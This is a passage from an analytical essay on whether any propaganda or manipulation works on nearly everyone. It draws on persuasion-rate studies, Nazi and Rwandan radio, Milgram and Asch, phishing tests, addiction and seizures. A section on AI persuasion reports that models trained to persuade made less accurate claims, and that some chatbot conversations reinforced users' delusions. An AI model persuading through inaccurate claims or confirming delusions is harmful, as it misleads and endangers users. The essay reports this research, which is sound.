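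An average correlation can also hide the occasions that matter most. Prakash Loungani, an economist at the International Monetary Fund, found that economists' average forecast predicted only two of the 60 recessions of the 1990s a year in advance. In ordinary years economists disagree about whether growth will be a little higher or lower, and their errors partly cancel. Before a recession, almost all of them were too optimistic. But they had read one another's forecasts, and an economist who predicts a recession alone risks looking foolish, so we can't tell from this record how many would have predicted one if they had worked separately.

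## Whether propaganda moves everyone alike

People working separately often make the same mistake when a question is hard for nearly everyone. Propagandists try to cause such mistakes deliberately by showing millions of people the same message. Those who argue that shared biases create shared vulnerabilities most often cite the successes of propaganda. If they are right, a skilful message should change the minds of most people who hear it.

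### How many people a message changes

Economists measure the power of a message by its persuasion rate. This is the share of people who change what they do, among those who received the message and were not already convinced. When researchers compare a group that a campaign targeted (T) with a control group (C), the formula is:

persuasion rate = (*y*T − *y*C) / ((*e*T − *e*C) × (1 − *y*0))

The *y* terms are the shares of each group who do what the message asks, the *e* terms are the shares who receive it, and *y*0 is the share who would act that way without any message. Researchers often cannot observe *y*0, so they use *y*C instead.

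Before a congressional election in 1998, canvassers in New Haven, Connecticut, went door to door urging people to vote. Turnout was 47.2% in the group they tried to visit and 44.8% in the control group, a difference of 2.4 percentage points. But they reached only 27.9% of the group, and about 44.8% of people would have voted anyway. The persuasion rate, meaning the share of people reached who voted but otherwise would not have, out of all those reached who otherwise would not have voted, was therefore 0.024 / (0.279 × 0.552), or 15.6%.

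The table shows some of the rates that DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010) calculated in *Persuasion* from studies of voters, customers and donors. The figures for mailed messages are minimums because nobody knows how many people read them.

| Message | Behaviour | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Woman's photograph added to a mailed loan offer, South Africa, 2003 | Applying for the loan | 0.7% |
| Mailed cards, New Haven, 1998 | Voting | 1.0% |
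| *New York Times* endorsement of Al Gore, 2000 | Supporting Gore | 2.0% |
| *Denver Post* endorsement of Gore, 2000 | Supporting Gore | 6.5% |
| Independent television station, Russia, 1999 | Voting for anti-Putin parties | 7.7% |
| Fox News on local cable, United States, 2000 | Voting Republican | 11.6% |
| Free *Washington Post* subscription, Virginia, 2005 | Voting Democratic | 19.5% |
| Doorstep appeal for a university, North Carolina, 2004 | Giving money | 29.7% |

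Each of these messages changed less than a third of the people it could have changed. The highest rate came from a small request made in person, which people may grant partly to end the conversation. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009), the working paper behind the review, describes another doorstep appeal, in which about 11% of the people who opened the door gave to a charity that ranked last of five in a survey.

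The five rates for news media allow a rough estimate of how strongly listeners fail together. Their average is 9.5% and their variance is 0.0035. If each rate is the share of people who fail in one situation, the failure correlation is 0.0035 / (0.095 × 0.905), or about 0.04. At that correlation, a very large audience would count as about 25 independent listeners. The rates come from four studies of different populations, and measurement errors inflate the variance. The calculation also leaves out everyone who was already convinced, who may have failed together long before the message arrived.

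Estimates of persuasion rates are probably too high, if anything. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* defines the rate as the chance that a message makes someone act who would not otherwise have acted, and concludes that the usual formula often overstates it. People also differ in how easily they are persuaded, and a study of a new television channel measures its effect only on those who watch because it became available.

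### Hitler's speeches and German radio

The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld followed voters in Erie County, Ohio, through the American presidential campaign of 1940 and found that it mostly brought out loyalties they already had. Lazarsfeld, a refugee from Europe, had in mind Nazi propaganda, the usual example of a campaign that nobody could resist. But the two sides in American campaigns are fairly evenly matched, so these campaigns are a poor test of what one-sided propaganda can do.

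Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, studied Hitler's campaigns. Between March 1927, when Bavaria lifted a ban on his public speaking, and the election of March 1933, Hitler made 455 public appearances before a total audience of at least 4.5 million, counting people each time they attended. In 1932 he travelled by chartered plane, which no campaigner had done before. The Nazi share of the vote rose from under 3% in 1928 to more than 37% in July 1932.

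Hitler's staff chose where he spoke, so simply comparing places he visited with places he did not would be misleading. Selb and Munzert first estimated how likely each area was to receive a visit, from factors such as the number of voters, the party's prospects there and the distance to an airfield. They then paired visited areas with unvisited ones that had been about as likely to receive a visit, and compared how the Nazi vote changed in each. They excluded areas next to a visited one, since residents might have gone to the rally or heard about it from friends.

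Hitler's speeches had a negligible effect in every election except the presidential runoff of April 1932, which followed a short and very one-sided campaign. According to IFLScience's *Hitler's Inflammatory Campaign Speeches Weren't The Deciding Factor In Nazi Party Rise*, his opponent, the 84-year-old Paul von Hindenburg, made no public appearances, and Hitler gained one to two percentage points where he held rallies.

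This is good evidence that a visit from Hitler added little to the Nazi vote in the place he visited, but weaker evidence about Nazi propaganda as a whole. If newspapers carried his words across the country, they could have changed minds in visited and unvisited areas alike, and comparing those areas would not have shown the effect.

Maja Adena and colleagues (2015) estimated the strength of the radio signal across Germany and compared voting in areas with good and poor reception. Until 1933 the government controlled political broadcasting and kept the Nazis mostly off the air, and the Nazi vote grew more slowly where reception was good. The Nazis took control of radio after Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and by the election five weeks later good reception was helping them.

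So listeners moved in whichever direction the radio pushed, as we would expect if they shared a vulnerability. But the same study found a much less uniform response to anti-Semitic broadcasts once the Nazis were in power. The broadcasts led more people to denounce Jews or take part in anti-Semitic acts in places where anti-Semitism had a long history, but had the opposite effect where it had historically been weak. Prior attitudes determined both the direction and the strength of the effect.

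Schooling followed a similar pattern. Using surveys taken decades after the war, Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth (2015) found that Germans who grew up under the Nazis were two to three times as likely as the general population to be committed anti-Semites. The increase was greatest in districts where anti-Semitic parties had done well before 1914. Although children heard the official message for years with little to contradict it, its effect still depended on what their neighbours already believed.

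### Hate radio in Rwanda

In 1994, members of Rwanda's Hutu majority killed at least 500,000 people from the Tutsi minority in about a hundred days. Throughout the killing, the radio station RTLM called for the extermination of the Tutsi. Most Rwandans depended on radio for news, since few owned televisions and many in the countryside could not read.

Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, estimated how much of the killing in Rwanda the radio station RTLM caused. Rwanda is so hilly that it was nearly a matter of luck whether a village could receive RTLM. He compared each village's reception with the number of its residents later prosecuted for violence. In total, the authorities prosecuted about 77,000 people for taking part with militias and 432,000 for acting outside them. One standard deviation more RTLM coverage went with 12 to 13% more participants, while reception of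 a station that did not call for genocide made no difference. He attributed about 51,000 participants, or 10% of the total, to RTLM.

That is an enormous number of killers, but a small share of Rwanda's population, which was then about seven million. Even if only one in ten Rwandans had been an adult within range of the station, the 51,000 would be about 7% of those adults. The figure also includes many people the station never reached. Spillovers from neighbouring villages account for 16,000 of the extra militia members, and direct exposure for only 6,000. The political scientist Scott Straus, who interviewed perpetrators, found that the broadcasts spurred on some key people, who did much of the recruiting face to face. The broadcasts therefore did great harm even though they moved only a few people, because those people recruited others.

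Critics of the estimate object that a signal map shows only who could have listened to RTLM. Many households may have had no radio, or may have heard the station in a bar in the next village. The placebo test with the other station counters the concern that places with good reception were more violent for some other reason, but it doesn't show that people near the transmitters listened more. Judging whether coverage is a good stand-in for listening would require detailed knowledge of Rwandans' listening habits.

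Straus also argued that the broadcasts mattered only within a wider setting of violence. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and violence in the Rwandan genocide II*, a comment on an early draft of the radio study, calls this plausible and points out that measuring the station's effect cannot disprove it. Such a measurement compares villages that were all in the same war, under a government that was organising the killing.

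The study also leaves doubt about whether RTLM exploited a bias. Along with its lies about the Tutsi, the station told listeners that the government would not punish anyone for killing Tutsi or taking their property, which was true. Someone who joined in because it had become safe and profitable was not mistaken about the facts. The episode shows that many people will do terrible things when the authorities encourage them, but it is less clear evidence that a clever message can deceive nearly everyone.

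The audience may have mattered here too. Yanagizawa-Drott found evidence, which he calls only suggestive, that the broadcasts had the most effect where people were less educated and where Tutsis were a relatively small minority.

### Hard to persuade, or persuaded in parallel

The studies suggest two different accounts of how audiences respond to propaganda. In Mercier's view, people check messages against what they already believe and reject most of those that go against their interests and opinions. Propaganda then succeeds mainly by giving people permission or a justification for something they already wanted. The German evidence on anti-Semitism fits this well. So does Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's (2018) review of 49 field experiments on campaigning in American general elections. Their best estimate of the average effect of campaign contact on which candidate people chose was zero.

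The political scientist Alexander Coppock thinks people respond more uniformly. Coppock (2016) ran 20 experiments in which people received persuasive information. He found no group that moved away from the information, whether he divided people by demographic traits, prior attitudes or combinations of the two. In most cases the changes lasted at least ten days. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2019) claims that everyone updates "in the same direction by about the same amount". With Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck, he later tested 49 political advertisements on about 34,000 people. The advertisements changed ratings of the candidates by only about 0.05 on a five-point scale, and the effect varied little between kinds of viewer.

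Mercier and Coppock can both be right, because how a person responds to a message is different from the opinion they end up with. Suppose that support for a demagogue runs from 0 to 100, on a bell curve with an average of 40 and a standard deviation of 20, and that people vote for him if their support is above 50. About 31% would already vote for him. Now a speech moves every listener up by exactly 5 points. It wins over those who were between 45 and 50, about 9% of the population, and 60% still vote against him. The persuasion rate is 9.3 / 69.1, or 13%, close to the rate for Fox News.

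In this example everyone is equally vulnerable to the message, yet most people don't cross the line because they started too far from it. Mercier would see an audience that the demagogue mostly failed to persuade, and Coppock would see one that moved in parallel. With a thousand copies of one person, all would cross the line if that person started at 47, and none would if they started at 30.

A persuasion rate of 13% could also result if 13% of the unconvinced were highly suggestible and nobody else responded at all. Researchers could not distinguish this from a uniform shift after one speech, but they could after several. If everyone moves 5 points each time and the effects add up, 98% of the population is convinced after ten speeches. If only the suggestible people respond, the nine speeches after the first convince nobody new.

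In practice the effects do not simply add up. DellaVigna and Gentzkow cite studies that found diminishing returns from repeating an advertisement. They also cite an experiment in Texas in which television advertisements strongly affected opinions of candidates for governor, but only briefly. Most audiences also hear the other side, which counteracts the effect. This may be why the clearest effects occurred where one side dominated, as in the 1932 runoff and on German radio after Hitler took it over. Small uniform responses that do little harm when people hear competing messages could do a great deal under a monopoly.

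Coppock's evidence for uniformity has limits. He compared groups, and two groups can have the same average response even if the individuals in each differ widely. Differences between groups are also hard to detect. Finding a difference between two groups of equal size that is as large as the average effect takes about four times as many people as finding the average effect itself. When that effect is tiny, even a large experiment can miss differences.

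Coppock found that people changed their opinions roughly as Bayes' rule requires, taking a weighted average of what they believed before and what they had just learned. Under that rule, people who know less beforehand give more weight to new information. Consumers who had never bought a new brand of yoghurt responded as strongly to one extra television advertisement a week as to a 10-cent price cut, while the effect on those who had tried it was a fifth as large and might have been zero. The independent Russian station had most influence on people who knew little about politics. The *Denver Post* probably persuaded more readers than the *New York Times* because it usually backed Republicans, so its support for Gore was more informative.

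Neither view easily explains why anti-Semitic broadcasts backfired in some German towns when none of Coppock's groups moved away from the position being argued. Coppock's participants read arguments and evidence in a survey, while German listeners heard a government that some of them hated incite people against their neighbours, and could see what followed. Resistance may depend on the source and on years of experience, neither of which a short survey can reproduce.

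### What tailoring adds

Tailored advertising gives researchers another way to measure how much people differ. If one message worked best on everyone, tailoring would add nothing. Suppose one message moves women by 6 points and men by 2, and another does the reverse. Sending everyone the same message gains 4 points on average, but sending each group the message that suits it gains 6. The extra 2 points exist only because the groups respond best to different messages.

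Tailoring messages by sex would add nothing if one message moved women by 6 points and men by 2, and another moved women by 3 and men by 1. The first message would be best for everyone, even though women respond three times as strongly as men. So the gain from targeting reflects differences in which message works best on a person, but not differences in how strongly people respond or differences the persuader doesn't know about.

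Ben Tappin and colleagues (2023) studied targeted advertisements about American policy issues. They tested advertisements on one sample, used a computer model to predict which would work best on each kind of person, and then showed those to new people. When all the messages concerned the same policy, targeting was at least 70% more persuasive on average than two other strategies. But the advantage appeared mainly on one of two issues, and matching advertisements to more than one personal characteristic added nothing. Targeting also helped less when the researchers used it to choose which policy to advertise to each person.

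The 70% gain applies to a small effect. Raising a shift of 2 points to 3.4 would not move many more people from one side of an issue to the other. The finding that one characteristic was enough suggests people differ in a few broad ways, such as party, that a persuader can easily use. Finer differences may exist, but nobody in that study managed to exploit them.

Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write a message for each of 8,587 people on one of four political issues, tailoring some messages to details the recipients had given, such as age and politics. The tailored messages moved support by 4.8 percentage points on average and the untailored ones by 6.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lisa Argyle and colleagues (2025) also found little advantage from customised messages over a single generic one.

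Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) got a different result when they had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4 online. Without information about its opponent, GPT-4 was about as persuasive as a human. When the researchers gave it facts such as the opponent's age, education and political affiliation, the odds that the opponent moved towards its side were 81% higher than in a debate with a human. The plausible range is wide, from 26% to 161%, but the result suggests that personal details help more in an exchange than in a single message.

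In a conversation, a persuader can also tailor its case without a profile of the person, because people state their own objections. Thomas Costello and colleagues (2024) asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to those reasons. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and was still that much lower two months later. People can hold the same false belief for different reasons, and a leaflet that rebuts one reason does not address the others.

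### Persuasion by AI systems

The largest experiments on persuasion now use AI systems, because one program can hold thousands of conversations under controlled conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models talk with nearly 77,000 people in Britain about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, and a conversation shifted their ratings about 50% more than a written message on the same subject.

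Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and telling it how to argue increased it by up to 27%. Giving it personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average. The most persuasive models used many facts and figures, and the density of such claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

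A mass of specific claims persuaded a very large and mixed audience, and knowing who somebody was hardly made it more persuasive. This is evidence that people share a vulnerability. It may not be a bias, since changing one's mind on hearing new facts is normally sensible. But few people can check dozens of claims in a few minutes, so a persuader who invents some of them can exploit this habit to create false beliefs.

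The size of the response varied more than the method did. In the most persuasive set-up, opinion moved by about 16 points on average, but by about 26 points among people who had initially disagreed, partly because someone who already agrees at 95 on a 100-point scale has only 5 points left to move. The pattern still counts against the idea that prior opinions stop people from responding to opposing arguments. Even a 26-point shift would leave many people unconvinced, since someone who started at 20 would reach only 46. In the experiment's follow-ups, 36 to 42% of the effect of conversations with one of the models remained after a month.

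Opinions about well-known politicians moved less. Before the 2024 American election, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 people talk to a chatbot that argued for one candidate. The chatbot for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while the one for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, supporters of the other side moved about 10 points. People who already know a lot about a candidate should move less, and Americans had been hearing about Trump for years. But the three countries also had different candidates and campaigns, so prior knowledge may not be the whole explanation.

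All these participants had agreed to take part and were usually paid. Outside an experiment, people can close the window, and those who most dislike a message are the least likely to finish it. The experiments are therefore a better measure of people's shared response to a message than of how much avoiding it protects them.

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Low persuasion rates in older studies may therefore reflect the limits of human persuaders as well as the variety of their audiences. A persuader three times as effective as a canvasser would still fail with two thirds of people if the canvasser wins over 11%, but with only about a tenth if the canvasser wins over 30%. The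 preprint's results may not apply to door-to-door canvassing, but if they did, how well people's different starting points protect them from persuasion would depend heavily on the request.

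## Whether any manipulation works on nearly every human

No propaganda campaign that researchers have measured persuaded most of the people whose minds it could have changed. But propaganda usually aims to change opinions people have held for years, while other manipulations require much smaller changes or don't involve opinions at all. If people are as alike as a monoculture requires, at least one manipulation should work on nearly everyone and seriously harm them.

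Each candidate manipulation needs three separate figures: the share of people it works on in one exposure, the share it eventually works on with repeated exposure, and how much harm it does. A card trick may fool a whole audience without harming anyone, while a swindle may fool only one person in a thousand but cost that person a house.

### Illusions

Visual illusions work on more people than almost any other manipulation. Most people see one of the two equal lines in the Müller-Lyer drawing as longer. But people disagree about what they see in some other images. In 2015, Rosa Lafer-Sousa and colleagues asked 1,401 people about a photograph of a striped dress that had started arguments online, and 57% saw it as blue and black while 30% saw it as white and gold. Even an illusion that works on everyone does little damage, because people can check it with a ruler and stop believing it.

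An illusion becomes dangerous when people must act before they can check it. In a 1954 experiment at the University of Illinois, 20 pilots who had not learned to fly by instruments lost their view of the horizon, as they would in cloud. The inner ear does not register a slow, steady turn, so the pilot of a banking plane feels level while it begins to descend. Nineteen went into a spiral dive and one stalled, after 178 seconds on average. In a real cloud they would probably all have died. The sample is small and nobody designed the illusion, but this human weakness seems to be both nearly universal and deadly. Pilots protect themselves by learning to trust an instrument over their own sense of balance.

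### Pictures that mislead machines and people

Someone who has an image-recognition program can calculate slight changes to a photograph that make the program mislabel it, though a person sees nothing odd. For some years this seemed to affect only machines.

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) gave early evidence that pictures altered to fool machines can also mislead people. People who saw the altered pictures only briefly made more mistakes than they did with the originals, and the alterations could push their answers towards a label that the researchers had chosen. In one experiment in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018), the alterations covered only 2% of each picture, near its edge, and 87% of people could guess better than chance what the machine had mistaken the picture for. This shows that people can work out what misled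 a machine, but not that they were misled themselves.

Two studies in 2023 found that altered pictures affected people who were not rushed. Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two altered versions of the same picture, such as a vase of flowers, and asked which looked more like a cat. More often than chance, people chose the version that the researchers had altered to look like a cat to a machine, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on a brightness scale of 256. Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo made larger changes, calculated from networks that are harder to fool, and people often saw the altered picture as a different kind of thing. In 2025 members of the same group used the method to help novices learn to sort moths and images of skin lesions more accurately, by having a network alter the training pictures to make them clearer.

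The smallest changes have only a slight effect, and an average cannot show whether everyone leaned a little towards the cat or a few people leaned a lot. None of these experiments changed what anyone believed or wanted once the picture was gone. They do show that human vision has weaknesses that no one could have found by drawing pictures and showing them to friends.

### Obedience and conformity

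In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers at Yale they were helping with a study of learning. Each sat at a panel of 30 switches, marked from 15 to 450 volts, and had to give another man a stronger shock after every wrong answer. The man was an accomplice and the shocks were fake. When volunteers hesitated, an experimenter told them to go on, and in the best-known version 26 of the 40 went to the last switch. People who only read the plan of the experiment expect very few to go that far, according to *Beliefs about Obedience Levels in Studies Conducted within the Milgram Paradigm*.

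The 65% figure comes from one version of many. In *Meta-Milgram*, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) combined 21 versions with a total of 740 volunteers, and found that 43.6% went to the end. Obedience depended on, among other things, how directive, legitimate and consistent the experimenter was, how close he was to the volunteer, and how close the volunteer was to the victim. None of 20 volunteers went to the end when two experimenters gave contradictory orders, but 37 of 40 did when they only had to help while someone else pressed the switches. Milgram was in effect searching for the arrangement that would make the most people obey, and in a couple of dozen attempts he found one that worked on over 90%.

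Thomas Blass's 2012 review put average full obedience at 61% in American studies and 66% elsewhere, although single studies ranged from 28% in Australia to 87.5% in South Africa, partly because their procedures differed. Grzyb and Doliński's *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim* (2017) found that most participants in a Polish study obeyed completely, and that they obeyed just as much when they expected to change places with the victim afterwards.

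Critics doubt that Milgram's volunteers were as obedient as they looked. In his own follow-up questionnaire, only 56% said they had fully believed the shocks were painful. Gina Perry, who studied his archive, and her colleagues later reported that those who believed this were more likely to refuse. Other psychologists think the volunteers continued because they believed in the scientific project. In *Shock Treatment* (2015), Haslam, Reicher and Millard restaged the experiment with 14 actors, and nearly all of them stopped once the experimenter said they had no other choice, the closest he came to giving an order. If these psychologists are right, the experiment worked by giving people a cause and would fail on anyone who did not share it.

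In Solomon Asch's conformity studies from the 1950s, one real participant sat among accomplices who all gave the same wrong answer to an easy question about the lengths of lines. Participants conformed on about 37% of these trials. About three quarters conformed at least once in 12 trials, and about a quarter never did. If everyone had had the same 37% chance of conforming on each trial, fewer than 1% would have held out through all 12, so some people must have been much more resistant than others.

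Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated Asch's experiment in Switzerland with 210 participants, who erred 33% of the time. The error rate fell to 25% when correct answers earned money. On political opinions, participants conformed 38% of the time. Intelligence and self-esteem did not predict who gave way, and openness was the only personality trait measured that did. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* lists a 2019 study of 76 students in Bosnia and Herzegovina in which 59% gave way at least once. Many people who conform in such experiments know the right answer. In Asch's studies, errors fell sharply when participants could write their answers privately or when a single accomplice told the truth.

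### Phishing

Many organisations test their staff with harmless imitations of phishing emails, which pose as messages from someone trustworthy to get the reader to click a link or type in a password. These tests provide the best figures on repeated exposure. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed eight months of them, covering 19,789 employees of a large healthcare organisation in San Diego.

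Each month, every employee received one of ten fake emails. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on the link in the least successful email, about an Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on the link in the most successful, about a change in vacation policy. An email on a closely related subject, enrolment in staff benefits, drew clicks from only 7.6%. In the first month 9.7% of employees clicked on a link, and by the end of the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once.

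These figures allow a rough test of whether the same people fell for every email. If they did, the share who ever clicked could not have been much above 31%, the share who clicked on the most effective email. If every employee had been equally likely to click on a given email, about 65% would have clicked at least once. The actual share was 56%, much closer to 65%, so most of these employees were neither immune nor especially gullible, and whether they clicked depended largely on the email and the day. Only 3.5% clicked four times or more.

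The variance in the ten emails' success rates implies a correlation of about 0.08 between employees' failures, so even a very large workforce would be equivalent to only about 12 people failing independently. Most of that correlation comes from the two or three most effective emails. An attacker who knew which emails those were would send only those and catch nearly a third of the staff at once.

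Training made little difference. Employees who saw training material whenever they clicked failed 1.7 percentage points less often than those who saw only an error page, and more than half of the training visits lasted under ten seconds.

Other organisations had different results, but none found an email that worked on everyone. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), 14,733 employees were the targets of eight fake emails over 15 months. 32% clicked at least once, and about four-fifths of those who clicked (25% of all the employees) went on to do something dangerous. Students did worse in *Phishing in an Academic Community* (2018), where three emails, each sent to 450 people, worked on 45%, 42% and 78% of them.

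Real frauds that strangers send to everyone succeed far less often than these tests. In 2008 Chris Kanich and colleagues took over part of the network of computers infected by the Storm worm and measured how well its spam worked. About 350 million emails advertising a pharmacy led to 28 attempted purchases. Spam filters stopped most of the messages, but readers also have more reason to trust an email that seems to come from their employer than one from an unfamiliar pharmacy.

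### Drugs and gambling

Addiction does more harm than a click, but most drugs addict a minority of their users. *Epidemiologic Analysis of Alcohol and Tobacco Use* reports that in a large American survey of people aged 15 to 54, about 32% of those who had used tobacco had become dependent on it, compared with about 15% for alcohol. In the same survey, the figures were 23% for heroin and 17% for cocaine. *Challenging the "Inoffensiveness" of Regular Cannabis Use* cites research from Australia, New Zealand and the United States in which about one in six or seven cannabis users became dependent.

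A smaller share of people get hooked on gambling. A 2024 review of surveys around the world, led by Lucy Tran, estimated that 46% of adults had gambled in the past year and 1.4% had a serious gambling problem, or about 3% of gamblers. Among people who played online casino or slot games, about 16% had a serious problem. The form of the game affects the risk, and companies can keep adjusting it.

All these figures leave out people who never try the drug or the game, so they overstate how much of the population would succumb. They may also understate how addictive a drug can be in the wrong surroundings. The sociologist Lee Robins interviewed American soldiers who had returned in 1971 from Vietnam, where heroin was cheap and easy to find. About 45% had used opiates there and about 20% had become addicted, or more than four in ten users. Yet only about 5% of those who had been addicted relapsed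 within ten months of coming home, so the addiction depended heavily on the place.

Nearly everyone who takes strong opioids in high doses for several weeks will suffer withdrawal when they stop. Addiction, in which a person keeps seeking the drug despite the harm, is much rarer. In a 2015 review, Kevin Vowles and colleagues estimated that it affects 8 to 12% of patients taking opioids for chronic pain.

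### Deep harm to very few

On 16 December 1997, about seven million Japanese children watched an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* in which the screen flashed red and blue about 12 times a second for several seconds. Afterwards 685 children, about one viewer in 10,000, went to hospital and 150 were admitted, according to *Concern of Photosensitive Seizures Evoked by 3D Video Displays* (2020). A closer study of Aichi prefecture estimated that 0.02% of children there, or one in 5,000, had a seizure. Three quarters of these children had no history of epilepsy.

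Photosensitive people have an unusually excitable visual system. *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy* cites estimates that flashing light produces abnormal brain activity in 0.3 to 8% of people, most of whom never have a seizure. *Visually sensitive seizures* (Fisher, Acharya and colleagues, 2022) estimates that up to one in 4,000 people can have one. Because so few people are susceptible, flashing lights are a poor weapon against a population, though they are effective against an individual known to be photosensitive. The paper describes how in 2016 someone sent a flashing image over Twitter to a journalist with epilepsy, who then had a seizure, and how in 2019 others posted such images to the Epilepsy Foundation's feed.

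Countries can also limit the stimuli that a manipulation relies on. After 1997, Japan restricted fast flashes and some colour changes on television, and *Red-light flashing pens and seizures in children* reports that fewer people there had seizures from broadcasts afterwards.

Some chatbot users have developed delusions during long conversations. In October 2025 OpenAI said that in a given week about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and about 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. Those shares come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users it claimed at the time. In January 2026 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere reported on 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. About one in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, for example by confirming a theory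 of persecution.

Neither figure shows how many people a chatbot made ill. About one person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia, so a company with hundreds of millions of users will have many who arrive with delusions. OpenAI counted users in a single week, so the share who ever show such signs could be much higher. The Anthropic figure is a share of conversations, and a heavy user may have hundreds in a year. Even so, both figures are roughly a thousand times too small for an exploit that works on nearly everyone.

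### Whether reach and depth trade off

The table ranks the candidates by the largest share of people that each one caught, whether in one exposure or over many.

| Candidate | Caught in one exposure | Ever caught | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of the horizon, for untrained pilots | 20 of 20 | not measured | Death, in a real cloud |
| Strong visual illusions | nearly everyone in many societies | nearly everyone in many societies | A wrong impression |
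| Milgram's experiment | 0–93%, depending on the version | not measured | A willingness to hurt a stranger |
| Phishing tests | 2–31% of hospital staff, up to 78% of students | 56% of hospital staff in eight months | A click or a lost password |
| Asch's experiment | about a third of answers | 59–75% in 12 or so trials | A wrong answer aloud |
| Addictive drugs | not measured | 15–32% of users in the American survey | Dependence, often for years |
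| Gambling | not measured | about 3% of gamblers in a year | Debt and dependence |
| Chatbot conversations | 0.07% of users in a week | not measured | Possible psychosis or mania |
| The *Pokémon* broadcast | 0.01–0.02% | not measured | A seizure |

In most of the table, exploits that catch nearly everyone do little harm, while the very harmful ones catch few people. A plausible reason is that ruining someone usually means getting them through several steps, and some people drop out at each.

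But the pattern may come partly from how the list was made. Researchers seldom study exploits that affect few people and do them little harm, so these are missing from the list. Exploits that affect many people and do them great harm attract so much attention that people ban them, regulate them or invent a defence. For example, Japan changed its broadcasting rules, and pilots now have an artificial horizon. With both kinds missing, the remaining exploits would show a trade-off between reach and depth even if the two were unrelated.

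There are counterexamples too. In Milgram's most effective version, over 90% of people took part in what, if they believed the setup, looked like serious harm to a stranger. The cloud fooled every pilot. Strong opioids addict only some of their users, but they cause withdrawal in almost anyone who takes enough of them for long enough, and a large overdose will kill anybody. Drugs act directly on the brain's chemistry, which differs far less between people than their opinions do. So the trade-off seems to hold best for manipulation through words, where a person's own beliefs can get in the way, and less well for exploits that act on the senses or the body.

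### What the absence of a universal exploit proves

Nobody knows of a message that would make nearly any listener do something ruinous. Either none exists, or nobody has been able to look for one properly.

The more thorough the search has been, the stronger the evidence that no message manipulates nearly everyone. Suppose someone starts with a 50% estimate that such a message exists. If human history had a 90% chance of revealing an existing one by now, the failure to find any should lower that estimate to about 9%. If the chance was only 10%, the estimate should fall only to about 47%.

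People seem to have searched thoroughly for a manipulation that works on nearly everyone. Preachers have sought converts for thousands of years, yet less than a third of humanity follows Christianity, the largest religion. Advertisers now test thousands of variations on millions of people, and most ads still change few minds.

There are also reasons to think the search for such manipulations has been poor. A swindler sees few victims, keeps no careful records and can't find out why one refused. People remember earlier attempts, so he can't try a thousand opening lines on the same fresh listener, as someone with a copy of that listener could. The success rates of the hospital's emails ranged from 2% to 31%, which suggests that the choice of subject matters a great deal and that its effect is hard to predict. Two of the weaknesses described above also stayed hidden until the right equipment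 existed. Fisher and colleagues note that the flicker and patterns that provoke seizures are rare in nature, and no one could compute an image that looked slightly more like a cat before neural networks existed.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, compares human minds to image-recognition programs, which work well on pictures like the ones they learned from but can fail badly on others. He argues that human minds also developed on a narrow range of experience. He used to think that people misbehave in rare cases, like software with a few bugs. He came to think it more likely that people behave sensibly only in a small region of possible situations and badly in much of the rest. For example, he asks what someone should do on discovering that a computer game has evolved creatures that seem to be conscious, and whether it is acceptable to switch the game off or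 delete one of two identical copies. Human intuition did not develop to handle such questions, so its answers may be close to random.

Dai also thinks that attackers have an advantage. A manipulator can easily check whether the target's mind has changed, but the target has trouble telling manipulation from useful information. He suggests that some wrong arguments might convince almost everyone.

Other researchers object that people can reason as well as react. People's quick judgements may be hopeless in strange situations, but if they think carefully they should often notice that something is odd. Human reasoning has also worked in settings very different from those in which it evolved, while the image programs fail on pictures almost identical to the ones they learned from. Some also argue that instinct can serve as a check on reasoning, as when people are revolted by a theory that requires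 mass killing. Others accept that some inputs make people behave badly but doubt that we can learn much about preventing this by comparing people with image programs.

Dai grants that instinct and reasoning can check each other, but points out that both can err in the same direction, as when people argue themselves into what they already want, and that one can be so confident that it overrules the other. He cites Nazism and cults as cases in which people have already got past both checks in others.

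The evidence in this section supports part of his argument. Flying in cloud, flickering screens and refined opioids are all unlike anything our ancestors experienced, and each exposed a weakness that ordinary life had not. But all three act on the senses or the brain's chemistry, not through argument. The evidence is much weaker for beliefs and values, and Nazism and cults never won over everyone who heard of them.

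A manipulator may not need one message that works on everybody, however. Some people who expect very powerful persuasion to be possible argue that no single salesman, politician or cult leader can win over most people, but most people would fall for at least one of them. The phishing tests support this on a small scale, since no single email fooled more than 31% of the hospital's staff, but 56% fell for at least one. A persuader who had all the approaches and could tell which one to use on each person might manipulate nearly everyone. That would be evidence that people differ in what persuades them, though the differences wouldn't protect them.

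## How separation protects people whose minds are alike

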